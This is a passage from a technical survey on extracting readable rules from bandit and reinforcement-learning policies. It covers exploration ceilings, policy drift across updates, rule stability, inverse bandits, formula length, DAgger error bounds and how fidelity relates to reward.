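Under Thompson sampling, the ceiling differs between contexts. Suppose B's estimated advantage is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.02 in every context. The bandit then takes the greedy arm with probability Φ(gap/0.02), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

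| Gap between the offers | Number of contexts | Probability of the greedy arm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2 | 69.1% |
| 0.03 | 1 | 93.3% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 99.4% |
| 0.07 or more | 3 | Over 99.9% |

The average is about 91.3%. In the two closest contexts, even the exact greedy rule mispredicts the logged offer nearly a third of the time.

Agreement is also a bad way to score rules that give probabilities. An exact copy of the epsilon-greedy policy that made its own random draws would match only 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of logged choices, fewer than the greedy rule does. Log loss is a better score. It is the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the rule gave to the logged arm. A rule with the correct 95% and 5% has a log loss of about 0.20, while a deterministic rule's log loss becomes infinite at the first exploratory choice.

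### Different offers on different days

A UCB bandit makes no random draws, so a rule can match it exactly at any one moment. Over a longer period, the same context can still get different arms. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *IBCB*, write the score of arm a in a linear UCB bandit as

score(a) = estimate(a) + α · √( x_aᵀ Ψ⁻¹ x_a ),

where x_a describes the arm and context, α sets the width of the margin, and the matrix Ψ is built from the cases in which the bandit has already acted. As similar cases accumulate in Ψ, the margin shrinks.

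A returning phone customer on a weekday has estimated purchase rates of 0.12 for A and 0.09 for B. On Monday the margins are 0.02 for A and 0.06 for B, so the scores are 0.14 and 0.15 and the customer sees B. By Thursday the bandit has shown B to many similar customers, which has reduced B's margin to 0.04 and its score to 0.13, so an identical customer sees A. The estimates, n, m and w are the same on both days, so the difference comes from the history of other customers. If this context gets B on three days out of ten, with equal traffic each day, a fixed rule can match at most 70% of the bandit's decisions in this context.

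Many systems update only after a batch of decisions. The estimates and margins stay fixed within a batch, so one rule can match the policy exactly until the next update. For Thompson sampling, Xu and colleagues derive the same score with the margin multiplied by a normally distributed random number. Batching doesn't remove that randomness, so the agreement ceiling still applies within each batch.

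### Rules for a policy that explores

There is little established practice for showing exploration to users. Maher and colleagues found no interfaces equivalent to theirs in the literature, although many organisations deploy contextual bandits.

The most direct remedy is to put probabilities in the rules. For the Thompson sampling bandit above, they would be:

| Customers | Probability of seeing B |
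|---|---|
| New, at a desktop on a weekday | 69% |
| Other new customers | 99.8% |
| Returning, on a phone at the weekend | 69% |
| Returning, on a phone on a weekday | 7% |
| Other returning customers | 0.3% |

The greedy rule needs only two clauses. This version needs five lines because it also has to separate close decisions from clear ones.

For UCB, the analyst can add uncertainty as a feature. The exact rule for returning phone customers on weekdays is then "B if its margin exceeds A's by more than 0.03". This explains both Monday's and Thursday's offers, and it stays correct as long as the estimates do. But customers can't check it, because the margin depends on data about other people.

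Another option is to label exploratory choices in the log. With UCB or Thompson sampling, the system can label every choice that differs from the greedy arm. An epsilon-greedy bandit can also record when it chose at random. These two labels mark different sets of choices. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, the bandit chooses at random in 10% of decisions, but half of those choices are still the greedy arm. In a shop with two offers, the greedy rule and the label for non-greedy choices together reproduce every logged decision. But the label is available only after the bandit has chosen, so it can't help predict the next choice.

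### Distilled Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling can be slow, because every decision needs a new draw and a new search for the best arm. Namkoong, Daulton and Bakshy (2020), in *Distilled Thompson Sampling*, move this work out of the live system by training a neural network to imitate the sampling. The method repeats four steps:

1. Update the distribution over parameters with the latest rewards.
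2. Take a large number of contexts and simulate the arm that Thompson sampling would choose in each.
3. Train a network that outputs probabilities over arms, with weights that make the simulated choices as likely as possible.
4. Let the network make the next batch of decisions by drawing from its probabilities.

The second step doesn't need rewards, so a company can use the features of every customer in its database. The network also outputs a propensity for each logged choice, which ordinary Thompson sampling doesn't calculate.

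The network's choices determine the data for the next update, so small copying errors could in principle feed on themselves. Namkoong and colleagues prove that this doesn't happen on average. They measure the copying error in a context by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ_a p(a) ln( p(a) / q(a) ),

where p(a) is the probability of arm a under Thompson sampling and q(a) is the network's. Their result concerns Bayes regret, which is regret averaged over the reward models that the bandit considered possible at the start, weighted by their initial probabilities:

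Bayes regret ≤ R(T) + c · Σ_t √( 2 · KL_t ).

Here R(T) is a regret bound of the kind that holds for Thompson sampling, KL_t is the average divergence over contexts in period t, and c is a constant. For linear rewards with d parameters, R(T) grows as d√T, ignoring logarithmic factors. Each period's copying error adds to the regret once and does not multiply later errors.

With a flexible enough network and N contexts for training, the total loss from copying over T updates is proportional to T/√N. For 100 updates and 100 million contexts, this term is 0.01, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that the bandit's initial distribution over reward models is correct. Namkoong and colleagues suspect that even small early errors could compound in the worst case, as opposed to on average.

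They tested the method on four problems: deciding whether to eat a mushroom, choosing a dose of the blood thinner warfarin, an artificial problem where exploration is especially important, and choosing the quality of videos uploaded to Facebook. The video data covered eight million uploads with randomly assigned quality. Networks with two layers of 100 units imitated three kinds of Thompson sampling, and their regret was similar to that of the originals on every problem.

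How much faster the copy ran depended on the original policy. For warfarin, with 20 possible doses, linear Thompson sampling took 3.96 milliseconds per decision and its copy took 0.18. For mushrooms, with two actions, the original took 0.72 milliseconds and the copy 0.18. A version of Thompson sampling that picks one of several stored networks at random took only about 0.23 milliseconds, so copying it saved little time but removed the need to store all the networks.

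An analyst could use rules instead of a network in the third step, but deterministic rules would not explore. They give some arms a probability of zero, which makes the divergence infinite and the bound useless. Rules with probabilities do better, but a short list has to average over different contexts. Suppose the analyst uses the shop's four-leaf tree and gives each leaf its average probability. New customers then see B 92% of the time, whatever their device and the day. Those on a phone at the weekend see A in 8% of visits instead of almost never, losing an average of 0.11 purchases each time. For those at a desktop on a weekday, A's share falls from 31% to 8%, so the bandit collects only a quarter as much data on A in one of the contexts where uncertainty is greatest.

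The average divergence is 0.056 for this tree and 0.0013 for the five-line table above. These divergences add about 0.34c and 0.05c per period to the regret bound. The added terms come from the form of the rules, so unlike the network's error, they don't shrink with more training contexts.

### Exploration that comes from model fitting

Some bandits explore without an explicit exploration step. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2025) studies bandits that always take the arm with the highest estimate from a boosted-tree model. Training adds small trees one at a time and stops when they no longer reduce the error on a randomly chosen validation set. A different random split can stop training earlier or later, and the resulting model may rank a different arm highest.

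In the simplest case, with two arms and no contexts, the model either predicts the same reward for both arms, which leads to a random choice, or learns the difference and chooses the better-looking arm. It learns the difference only if the same arm does better in both the training and validation halves of the data. Li and colleagues prove that, for large samples, the probability of choosing the worse-looking arm approaches the one-sided p-value of a test for equal rewards. Thompson sampling chooses that arm with a similar probability. With 100 trials per arm and success rates of 60% and 50%, the probability is about 8%.

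They also ran simulations based on about 200,000 decisions from an email campaign with 50 possible offers. When customers' preferences shifted during the run, models with this early stopping adapted faster than fully trained ones, and adding explicit exploration helped little or not at all. In a simpler simulation with only two context features, carefully tuned explicit exploration did better. The proof covers only problems with two arms and no context.

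A decision tree extracted from a single trained model can match that model exactly until the next training run and still misrepresent how the system behaves. To estimate the probability of choosing each arm, the analyst has to refit the model many times on the same data with different random splits and count how often each arm ranks first.

Something similar happens in deep reinforcement learning. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of DQN, an algorithm that learns to play Atari games, a single training update changed the greedy action in about 10% of all states. Much of this change may be unnecessary, but it provides enough exploration that the algorithm can work without choosing random actions (ε = 0). Rules extracted from a neural bandit can therefore change because the greedy arm has changed in many contexts, even if the bandit has learned nothing important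 about rewards.

### When OR becomes AND

Suppose that after another week the constant in the shop's model moves from −0.09 to −0.11 and the other coefficients stay the same. B's advantage falls by 0.02 in every context:

| n | m | w | Old advantage | New advantage | Greedy arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.09 | −0.11 | A |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.07 | A |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.03 | −0.05 | A |
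| 0 | 1 | 1 | +0.01 | −0.01 | B, now A |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +0.01 | −0.01 | B, now A |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | +0.05 | +0.03 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +0.07 | +0.05 | B |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.11 | +0.09 | B |

Being new contributes 0.10, which no longer outweighs the constant by itself, so a new customer must also be on a phone or visit at the weekend. The policy changes from n ∨ (m ∧ w) to n ∧ (m ∨ w). In DNF, the old clauses are n and m ∧ w, and the new ones are n ∧ m and n ∧ w. The two rules share no clause but agree in six of eight contexts. If the new estimates are right, keeping the old rule loses only 0.0025 purchases per visit.

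Local explanations change more than decisions do. The set of minimal sufficient conditions changes in all eight contexts. A new customer on a phone at the weekend still sees B, but being new no longer guarantees it. A returning customer at a desktop on a weekday still sees A, and being a returning customer is now enough to explain that by itself.

The coefficients show less change, because only the constant has moved. Côté and Côté (2026), in *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing*, measure change this way for models that add up a separate contribution from each feature and pair of features. They compare each contribution before and after retraining and average the squared differences. In tests on three car insurance datasets, simple steps such as keeping the training settings fixed made boosted models much more stable, with a negligible effect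 on performance. Stability matters because experts may lose trust in a model whose interpretation changes with every update.

With the other coefficients fixed, the shop's formula switches between OR and AND whenever the constant crosses −0.10. If the constant fluctuated around this value, the published rule would keep changing, with almost no effect on sales. Labelling close decisions "either", as Craven suggests, helps here. If both contexts with a gap of 0.01 get this label, "B if n" is correct in the other six, before and after the switch.

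### Keeping the rules up to date

A classifier that learns to imitate a bandit from its log can make errors because the log mixes old and new versions of the policy. In one of Xu and colleagues' simulations, a linear classifier trained on 20,000 choices that a UCB bandit had made while learning matched the bandit's final policy in 79% of new decisions. When trained on only the first half of the log, it matched in 66%. Some of these errors may instead come from the classifier or, in the second case, from having less data.

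Because the policy keeps changing, each set of rules and each logged decision needs a version number that identifies a stored copy of the bandit. After an update, the analyst can measure the old rules' fidelity to the new bandit by running both on the same contexts. In the shop, fidelity would fall from 100% to 75%. If the bandit updates after every customer, storing a copy once a day may be more practical, as long as the analyst checks how much the policy changes within a day.

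Refitting the tree after every update, as Meta does whenever it retrains a model, keeps the rules accurate. But as with a frozen bandit, part of the difference between two trees may come from the tree learner. *Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (2023) gives a health-care example in which the tree learner causes a model to change notably on retraining. Using the same contexts and settings for both fits removes some of this variation.

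Large changes also take time to review. Simmons, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Minimising changes to audit when updating decision trees*, make the amount of change part of the objective. Their algorithm, Keep-Regrow, looks for a tree with a low value of

errors + α · (number of nodes) + β · (number of new nodes),

where a node is a test or a leaf. At each node, the algorithm either keeps the existing test or leaf and updates what lies below it, or grows a new subtree. If a test changes, everything below it counts as new.

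Take 800 visits to the shop, 100 in each context, and set α to 5, the researchers' default. The old tree gets 200 visits wrong under the new policy. Keep-Regrow's choice depends on β:

- Below 16, it keeps the test on n, rebuilds both branches and matches the new policy exactly.
- Between 16 and 120, it settles for "B if n", which gets 100 visits wrong but has only one new node.
- Above 120, it leaves the old tree as it is.

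On six public classification datasets, with updates of 1,000 cases, a β of 1 reduced accuracy by less than a percentage point compared with full retraining, and the trees stayed more similar. For rules that describe a bandit, a small β is a good way to choose between trees of nearly equal fidelity, but a large β can hide a real change in the policy from reviewers.

### Reporting a change by the cases it affects

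An update affects customers in the contexts where the old and new versions of the bandit choose different actions. In the shop, these contexts are ¬n ∧ m ∧ w and n ∧ ¬m ∧ ¬w. A report could describe the change like this: "Returning phone customers at the weekend and new desktop customers on weekdays now see A instead of B. Together they make up 25% of visits."

*Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules* (Rida, Lesot and colleagues, 2023) automates this with DeltaXplainer. The method runs both versions on the same cases, labels each case 1 if they disagree and 0 otherwise, and fits a decision tree to the labels. Each path that ends in disagreement becomes a rule, reported with the number of cases it covers. The method needs only the models' outputs, so it also works for two versions of a bandit with two arms.

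They tested it on pairs of random forests. In each pair, the second forest had learned from additional data that the researchers had altered. These are the results for a dataset on electricity prices, with each leaf covering at least 1% of the cases:

| Change in the new data | Rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift in some features | 7.5 | 86% | 82% |
| Small random noise | 2.0 | 52% | 25% |
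| Shuffled feature values | 30.3 | 57% | 51% |

Precision and recall here refer to the "disagree" label. After a large shift, the disagreements were concentrated in a few regions and easy to describe. With small random noise, the rules missed three-quarters of the disagreements. A bandit's routine updates may resemble this harder case, because they mostly reverse decisions that were already close. The report should therefore begin with the total share of contexts that changed arm, which can be calculated without a tree, and add the average gap in estimated reward between the old and new arms.

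Language models can also describe such differences in words. *VERBA* (2025) reports that their descriptions were accurate even when the two models being compared were of the same type and differed only in their training data.

### Inferring how beliefs changed

Anyone who runs a bandit can save its coefficients after every update and see how its estimates changed. An outsider may have only the contexts and choices. These are also all that is available for human decision-makers, who keep no record of their beliefs. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2022) try to reconstruct the beliefs from the contexts and choices alone.

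One approach treats the decision-maker as a bandit that uses a form of Thompson sampling with a linear reward model. The decision-maker's beliefs are the probability distribution over the model's weights. The observer doesn't see the rewards and has to infer these beliefs at every step.

One version of the method assumes that the decision-maker updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. It alternates between simulating rewards and weights that would fit the observed choices, and improving its estimates of the initial beliefs and the true weights. The other version assumes only that large jumps in beliefs from one decision to the next are unlikely.

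Hüyük and colleagues applied the second version to liver transplants in the United States, using data on patients registered from 1995 to 2020. Whenever an organ became available, the context was the set of patients on the waiting list, described by eight features of the patient and organ. The choice was which patient received the organ. They measured a feature's importance by the absolute value of its weight as a share of the total.

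In 2000 the least important feature was INR, a measure of how slowly blood clots. In 2002 the transplant system introduced the MELD score, which ranks patients by the severity of their liver disease and gives heavy weight to INR and creatinine. Both features became much more important over the following years. They lost importance towards the end of the decade, as more patients received priority through exceptions to the score, and regained it after a cap on exceptions in 2015. The method had no information about these policies. Bilirubin, another part of the score, became more important only from 2008, and the researchers could only suggest reasons for the delay.

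The match with policy changes is encouraging, but nobody recorded the doctors' actual beliefs, so simulations are the only direct test of accuracy. The researchers simulated seven kinds of decision-maker and compared their methods with one that assumes fixed preferences. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and inferred weights:

| Simulated decision-maker | Fixed preferences | Bayesian version | Smooth version |
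|---|---|---|---|
| Learns by Thompson sampling | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Learns everything at one moment | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Learns at a steady rate | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.13 |

The largest gain came when beliefs changed suddenly, even though the smooth version treats jumps as unlikely. When learning was steady, assuming fixed preferences was not much worse. Hüyük and colleagues caution that the method finds beliefs that would explain the choices but doesn't reveal anyone's real intentions. It outputs a set of weights for each point in time, so anyone who wants rules still has to extract them from the weights, for example one set of rules per year.

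### A faster method for batches

The Bayesian version assumes the bandit updates after every decision, and it needs a lot of simulation. Xu and colleagues' IBCB is for bandits that update in batches and replaces the simulation with one optimisation problem.

Each observed choice implies an inequality, because the chosen option must have had the highest score. In a UCB score, the margin depends only on past contexts and choices, which the observer can see. The estimate also depends on past rewards, which are hidden. IBCB replaces each hidden reward with its expected value under the unknown weights θ. Every inequality then becomes linear in θ, and the method solves

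minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to one inequality for each rejected option.

This is a quadratic programme, a standard type of problem that existing software solves quickly. Thompson sampling multiplies the margin by a random number that averages zero, so IBCB leaves the margin out.

Xu and colleagues tested IBCB on simulated bandits, using synthetic data and film ratings from MovieLens. Each bandit made 20 batches of 1,000 decisions, choosing among ten options each time. The table shows how often the inferred weights led to the same choice as the bandit's final policy in new decisions. The synthetic results are for rewards without added noise.

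| Data and bandit | Fixed preferences | Bayesian version of Hüyük and colleagues | IBCB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, UCB | 82.8% | 80.0% | 85.6% |
| Synthetic, Thompson sampling | 81.6% | 74.0% | 85.6% |
| MovieLens, UCB | 86.4% | 76.7% | 88.4% |
| MovieLens, Thompson sampling | 87.0% | 75.9% | 84.4% |

IBCB was the most accurate in three of the four cases. Xu and colleagues suggest that it did worse than the fixed-preference method in the fourth because it ignores the randomness of Thompson sampling. It was also the fastest, taking about 7 seconds on the synthetic UCB data, compared with 37 for the fixed-preference method and 86 for the Bayesian version. But the comparison with the Bayesian version is uneven, because that method was designed for updates after every decision and received only a sample of the data. IBCB relies on linear rewards and on knowing when the bandit updated. Even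 under these favourable conditions, the inferred weights led to a different choice from the final policy in 12% to 16% of decisions, so rules extracted from them would start with those errors.

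## Formula length and decisions with later effects

A bandit that has stopped exploring and learning can still have a policy that takes hundreds of clauses to write down.

### When a policy counts features

Suppose the shop has 11 yes-or-no features instead of three. Each true feature adds 0.02 to B's advantage, and the constant is −0.11. Five true features add 0.10 and six add 0.12, so the bandit offers B when at least six are true. A weighted sum expresses this policy in one line:

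x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₁ ≥ 6.

The shortest DNF for the same policy has one clause for every set of six features, which makes 462 clauses. For a customer with exactly six true features, at least one clause must be true. If that clause left out one of the six, it would stay true when that feature became false, and the formula would offer B to someone with only five true features. The clause must therefore contain all six, so every set of six needs its own clause. With 21 features, the same argument gives 352,716 clauses of 11 literals each.

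A decision tree for the 11 features needs 924 leaves, half for each offer, but it reaches a decision for any customer in at most 11 tests. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) measure the effort of following a single decision separately from the effort of reading the whole program. They approximate the first by the time the program takes to compute one action, and the second by its size in bytes. A large tree can score well on time even if it scores badly on size.

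The analyst can shorten the rule by counting fewer features, for example by offering B when at least three of the first five are true. The table assumes each feature is true half the time, independently of the others. The benefit is the extra reward over showing everyone the same offer.

| Features counted | Clauses | Fidelity | Share of the benefit kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 62% | 37% |
| 3 | 3 | 69% | 55% |
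| 5 | 10 | 75% | 69% |
| 7 | 35 | 81% | 81% |
| 9 | 126 | 88% | 91% |
| 11 | 462 | 100% | 100% |

Going from nine features to eleven adds 336 clauses and recovers only 9% of the benefit, because the nine-feature rule errs only where the offers differ by 0.01. A shop that wants to replace the bandit might settle for a rule with 35 clauses. An auditor who needs the exact policy should read the weighted sum or use a tree with TREPAN's "at least m of n" tests; the tree needs only one such test here. The original shop's rule is short because its weights are very unequal.

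### Slanted boundaries

Numerical features cause a similar problem. Suppose the shop scores each customer's use of its app, p, and of its website, q, from 0 to 1, and the bandit offers B when p is greater than q. On a chart of p against q, the boundary between the offers is a diagonal line. A threshold on one feature gives only a vertical or horizontal line, so a rule built from such thresholds approximates the diagonal with a series of steps.

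If the scores are independent and evenly spread, a rule with m well-placed clauses disagrees with the bandit for a share of customers equal to

1 / (4m + 2).

A formula with one clause differs from the bandit's choice for a sixth of customers, and a formula with ten clauses differs for 2.4%. Bringing the share below 1% takes 25 clauses, bringing it below 0.1% takes 250, and no finite number of clauses matches the bandit exactly.

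The staircase disappears if a literal may compare a weighted sum of features with a threshold, as in p − q > 0. *ORCAID* extracts rules of this kind from policies with continuous actions, such as how hard a car should accelerate. It grows a tree whose tests can be slanted and whose leaves each contain a linear formula for the action. To find a test, it draws many boundaries through randomly chosen situations, keeps the best one, and adjusts it if the error is still too large. ORCAID then merges neighbouring leaves when one formula fits both well enough, and writes the conditions for each merged region as a simplified DNF.

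One example is Mountain Car, a standard task in which a car must gain speed in a valley before it can climb out. ORCAID reduced a neural network's policy to two rules built from three conditions, and the rules performed as well as the network. One rule sets the acceleration to 0.8x + 0.4 and the other to 0.6x − 0.5v − 0.9, where x is the car's position and v its velocity.

On nine control tasks, ORCAID usually earned at least as much reward as three other kinds of surrogate. Ordinary trees sometimes earned less than 75% of the original policy's reward. The closest competitor, Cubist, tests one feature at a time and needed larger models. However, the size measure counts coefficients and conditions, and the readability ratings came from six language models rather than people.

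A slanted condition can also hide complexity instead of removing it. For a two-armed linear bandit, one slanted condition over all the features reproduces the policy exactly, but it is still the list of coefficients that the analyst wanted to replace. Slanted conditions are most useful when each combines two or three features that a reader can sensibly compare.

### Features without names

A short rule doesn't help people who don't know what its features mean. Many systems first pass an image or a browsing history through a neural network, which compresses it into a list of numbers called an embedding. A rule such as "B if e₇ > 0.42" may match the bandit perfectly without helping a customer understand its choices. If engineers retrain the network, e₇ may come to measure something else, which would make the old threshold meaningless.

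ReShap, the method of Qian and colleagues, produces trees that are easier to interpret when their features have names. Its Atari trees use 16 unnamed features, while its tree for Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, uses physical measurements. One path in the Lunar Lander tree fires the main engine if the vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and the rate of rotation is at most 0.02. A reader can see that this slows a falling craft.

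Kohler and colleagues avoided embeddings in Atari by using versions of the games that describe the objects on the screen. These descriptions contain 180 numbers for Seaquest and 452 for Breakout, so a rule that uses named features can still be long.

### How small errors grow

When a copied bandit policy makes a mistake, it loses at most one round's reward. In a game, or in a shop where today's offer affects whether the customer comes back, a mistake also changes the next situation. The copy may then face a situation that is missing from the training data because the teacher never reached it.

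*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) bounds the loss added when a copy acts differently from its teacher. Suppose a task has T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε_t be the probability that the copy and the teacher choose different actions at step t in situations the teacher reaches, and let ε be the average of ε_t over all steps.

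Until its first mistake, the copy meets the same situations as the teacher, so the probability that the first mistake comes at step t is at most ε_t. After that, the copy might pay the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, including the current one. There are T − t + 1 of these, so

Extra cost ≤ Σ_t ε_t (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σ_t ε_t = T²ε.

The bound describes the worst case, but Ross and colleagues point to problems where the total loss does grow with the square of T. Suppose a copy has a fidelity of 99.9% in the teacher's situations, and every step after its first mistake is also wrong. On average, it gets 4.9 steps wrong in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task, nearly four times as many. With a fidelity of 99%, it gets 37 of 100 steps wrong, whereas a bandit copy with the same fidelity gets one decision in 100 wrong.

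### Letting the copy collect the data

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the remedy that Ross and colleagues propose. It is the method that VIPER extends, and it works as follows:

1. Run the teacher, record its situations and actions, and train a copy on them.
2. Run the copy and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher which action it would take in each of these situations.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new copy, and return to step 2.

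After a set number of rounds, the analyst keeps the copy that performs best in validation. The training data include situations that follow from the copy's mistakes, so the copy can learn how the teacher would recover.

This changes the bound. Let ε_t now be the error rate at step t in situations the copy itself reaches, with average ε. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine transferring control from the teacher to the copy one step at a time, so that the copy first acts only at step 1, then at steps 1 and 2, and so on. Each transfer changes the action at one step with probability ε_t, and a changed action costs at most u. Adding up all T transfers gives

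Extra cost ≤ u · Σ_t ε_t = uTε.

If T is 100, ε is 0.01 and the teacher can undo any mistake at a cost of at most u = 3, the copy's extra cost is at most uTε = 3. If mistakes are irreversible, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again T²ε. DAgger also can't lower ε below the smallest error the copy's form allows, which is a serious limit for a small set of rules.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger with linear copies in two games. In a kart-racing game, a person demonstrated the steering. A copy trained only on the person's laps didn't improve with more data, because the laps were similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track after 15 rounds of training. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A copy trained only on the program's games often got stuck right next to obstacles, a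 position the teacher never reached. Copies trained with DAgger learned to get out, and the best covered about 3,030 units of distance per stage, out of 4,200 to 4,300.

An analyst who extracts rules from a sequential policy should therefore measure fidelity both in the situations that arise when the teacher chooses the actions and in those that arise when the rules do.

### Fidelity and reward in recent studies

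Kohler and colleagues ran the largest comparison, copying neural networks into about 40,000 policies, of which some 35,000 were for simple control tasks, 5,000 for simulated robots and 400 for Atari games. The copies were linear formulas, trees with ordinary or slanted tests, and small neural networks. To compare size and speed fairly, they rewrote the copies as plain Python programs that carry out one operation at a time.

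DAgger clearly outperformed plain imitation on the control and robot tasks. Copies almost always matched their teachers on the simple tasks but fell short on average on the robot and Atari tasks. No type of copy was best everywhere, since a small neural network gave the best balance of reward and simplicity on Lunar Lander and a tree gave the best balance on Pong. Some fairly simple programs solved Pong, which has 20 features, but none solved Seaquest, which has 180. The number of features was also the best predictor of how complex a good policy had to be.

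*Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* trains its surrogates on very few situations. SILVER calculates Shapley values, which divide a policy's output among the features according to each feature's average contribution over every possible order of adding them. It sorts situations with similar Shapley values into one group per action. For each pair of groups, it then picks a situation about midway between them, where the policy should be close to switching actions. The original version inferred the action there from the nearest groups, which works for two actions but becomes ambiguous with more. The newer version uses the action the policy chooses in that situation.

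SILVER trains each surrogate on one borderline situation per pair of actions. That is 36 situations for Ms. Pac-Man, which has nine actions, and 153 for RoadRunner, which has 18. One Ms. Pac-Man surrogate agreed with its agent in 82.9% of situations but scored poorly, while a RoadRunner tree agreed in only 54.7% and scored better than its agent. Borderline situations may also be a poor training set because they leave out the ordinary ones that make up most of a game.

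In ReShap, Qian and colleagues dropped this selection and trained surrogate trees on all the situations their agents visited. The trees earned almost the same reward as two of the three agents in Ms. Pac-Man and RoadRunner. The third agent, trained with the A2C algorithm, never changed its action in either game, so a tree with a single leaf copied it perfectly.

Lunar Lander gave more varied results. The table shows the surrogates' reward as a percentage of the agent's, for agents trained with three algorithms:

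| Agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

For the DQN agent, the tree had higher fidelity than logistic regression (78.0% against 73.0%) but earned less than a quarter as much reward. ReShap uses plain imitation, so its surrogates aren't trained on the situations their own errors lead to. Linear regression has another flaw. It predicts the action's number and rounds it, so when actions 1 and 3 fit about equally well, it may choose action 2, which can be worse than either.

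In the ORCAID experiments, too, surrogates with smaller action errors didn't always earn more reward. In a sequential task, an analyst therefore has to run the rules and measure their reward as well as their fidelity.

### Small trees that ignore part of the teacher

Copying a policy exactly can produce a much larger tree than the task needs. In *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, Vos and Verwer (2023) searched directly for the highest-reward tree with at most three levels of tests. In a navigation task on a 5 × 5 × 5 grid, an exact copy of the best policy had 68 tests, while their tree had seven and performed equally well. Trees of this size came close to the best possible reward in eight of 13 small tasks.

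The search also exposed a weakness of imitation in Frozen Lake, where an agent crosses a slippery grid with holes in it. On the 12 × 12 version, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the directly optimised tree 0.68, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the best policy 1. The teacher often travelled through the right side of the grid, so VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy the teacher's actions there. But its small tree couldn't follow the teacher's route and seldom reached that side, and it had too few leaves left to avoid the holes on the left. The direct search needs a complete description of how actions change situations, which is rarely available outside small models.

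Pruning is more widely applicable because it needs only a simulator. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* starts with trees of up to 1,024 leaves copied from neural networks. Its most successful method removes the least-visited nodes, runs the smaller tree, and undoes the cut if the reward falls too far. The reward check is needed because a rarely used test may still be essential when it applies.

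For a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, the network scored an average of 262 points and the unpruned tree 236.5. The tree's average fell to 137.9 after pruning to 116 leaves, then rose to 206.4 at 32 leaves. Part of this recovery may be chance, because even the 32-leaf tree's scores had a spread of 91 points. On harder tasks, much of the loss came before pruning. For a simulated running robot, for example, the network scored 8,898 and the unpruned tree only 5,023.

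Neither the direct search nor the pruning checks whether the small tree still makes the teacher's choices.

### The plan behind a single action

Rules for a sequential policy can be exact and still omit the reason for an action. In the shop example, a returning phone customer at the weekend is slightly more likely to buy after seeing B. Suppose B is a discount, and customers who see it are less willing to pay full price on their next visit.

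| Offer today | Purchases today | Purchases at the next visit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

A bandit offers B because it compares only today's figures, while a system that plans for both visits offers A. The rule "A for returning phone customers at the weekend" describes the planner correctly, but a manager who checks it against today's sales would think the rule was a mistake. Another system might follow the same rule because it underestimates B's sales today. Comparing the two systems' actions in more contexts may not reveal which one is mistaken.

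The missing information is in the system's Q values, which combine immediate and later reward. If the system estimates the two parts separately, an analyst could print them next to each rule. For this customer, the note would read "0.01 fewer purchases now, 0.03 more at the next visit".

Rules can give the right action in every state without describing a plan with many steps. In Mountain Car, the car has to roll away from its goal to gain speed. ORCAID's two rules give the right acceleration for every position and velocity, but a reader has to work through many steps to discover why the car reverses. The ORCAID paper deliberately leaves out explanations of behaviour over time.

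### Choosing a rule before the action

Tec, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning*, try to build the explanation into the decision. Their system allocates scarce resources, such as heat warnings or monitoring devices for patients. At each step,

1. a language model reads a description of the situation and writes down its reasoning;
2. it proposes five candidate rules;
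3. a small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, picks one of them;
4. the language model chooses an action, using the rule, the description and its earlier reasoning;
5. it writes an explanation for people to read.

One published rule is to issue a heat warning when the heat index is above 105°F and at least three warnings remain. On a day with a heat index of 107°F and four warnings left, the rule leads to a warning.

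The word "bottleneck" suggests that everything relevant to the action passes through the rule, but the language model also sees the full description and its own reasoning. The action therefore comes from a distribution

P(action | rule, reasoning, description).

The rule determines the action in a given situation only if this distribution always gives the same action, whatever the reasoning. The heat rule may do this at 107°F, if the model follows it. The rule gives no instruction for 104°F or for when two warnings are left, so the model has to choose an action on some other basis. The system also writes new rules at every step, so a rule explains at most one decision and may not hold the next day.

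An experiment by Tec and colleagues suggests that good decisions don't require rules that reveal the action. During training, a language model judges whether each rule is enough to infer the best action, has enough detail about the current situation, and is compatible with the chosen action. These judgments become an extra reward. When the researchers removed this reward in the heat-warning task, the system performed as well as before or slightly better, but its rules became more generic and less predictive of the best action. The language model judged the rule compatible with the action at every step, so that criterion couldn't distinguish good rules from bad ones.

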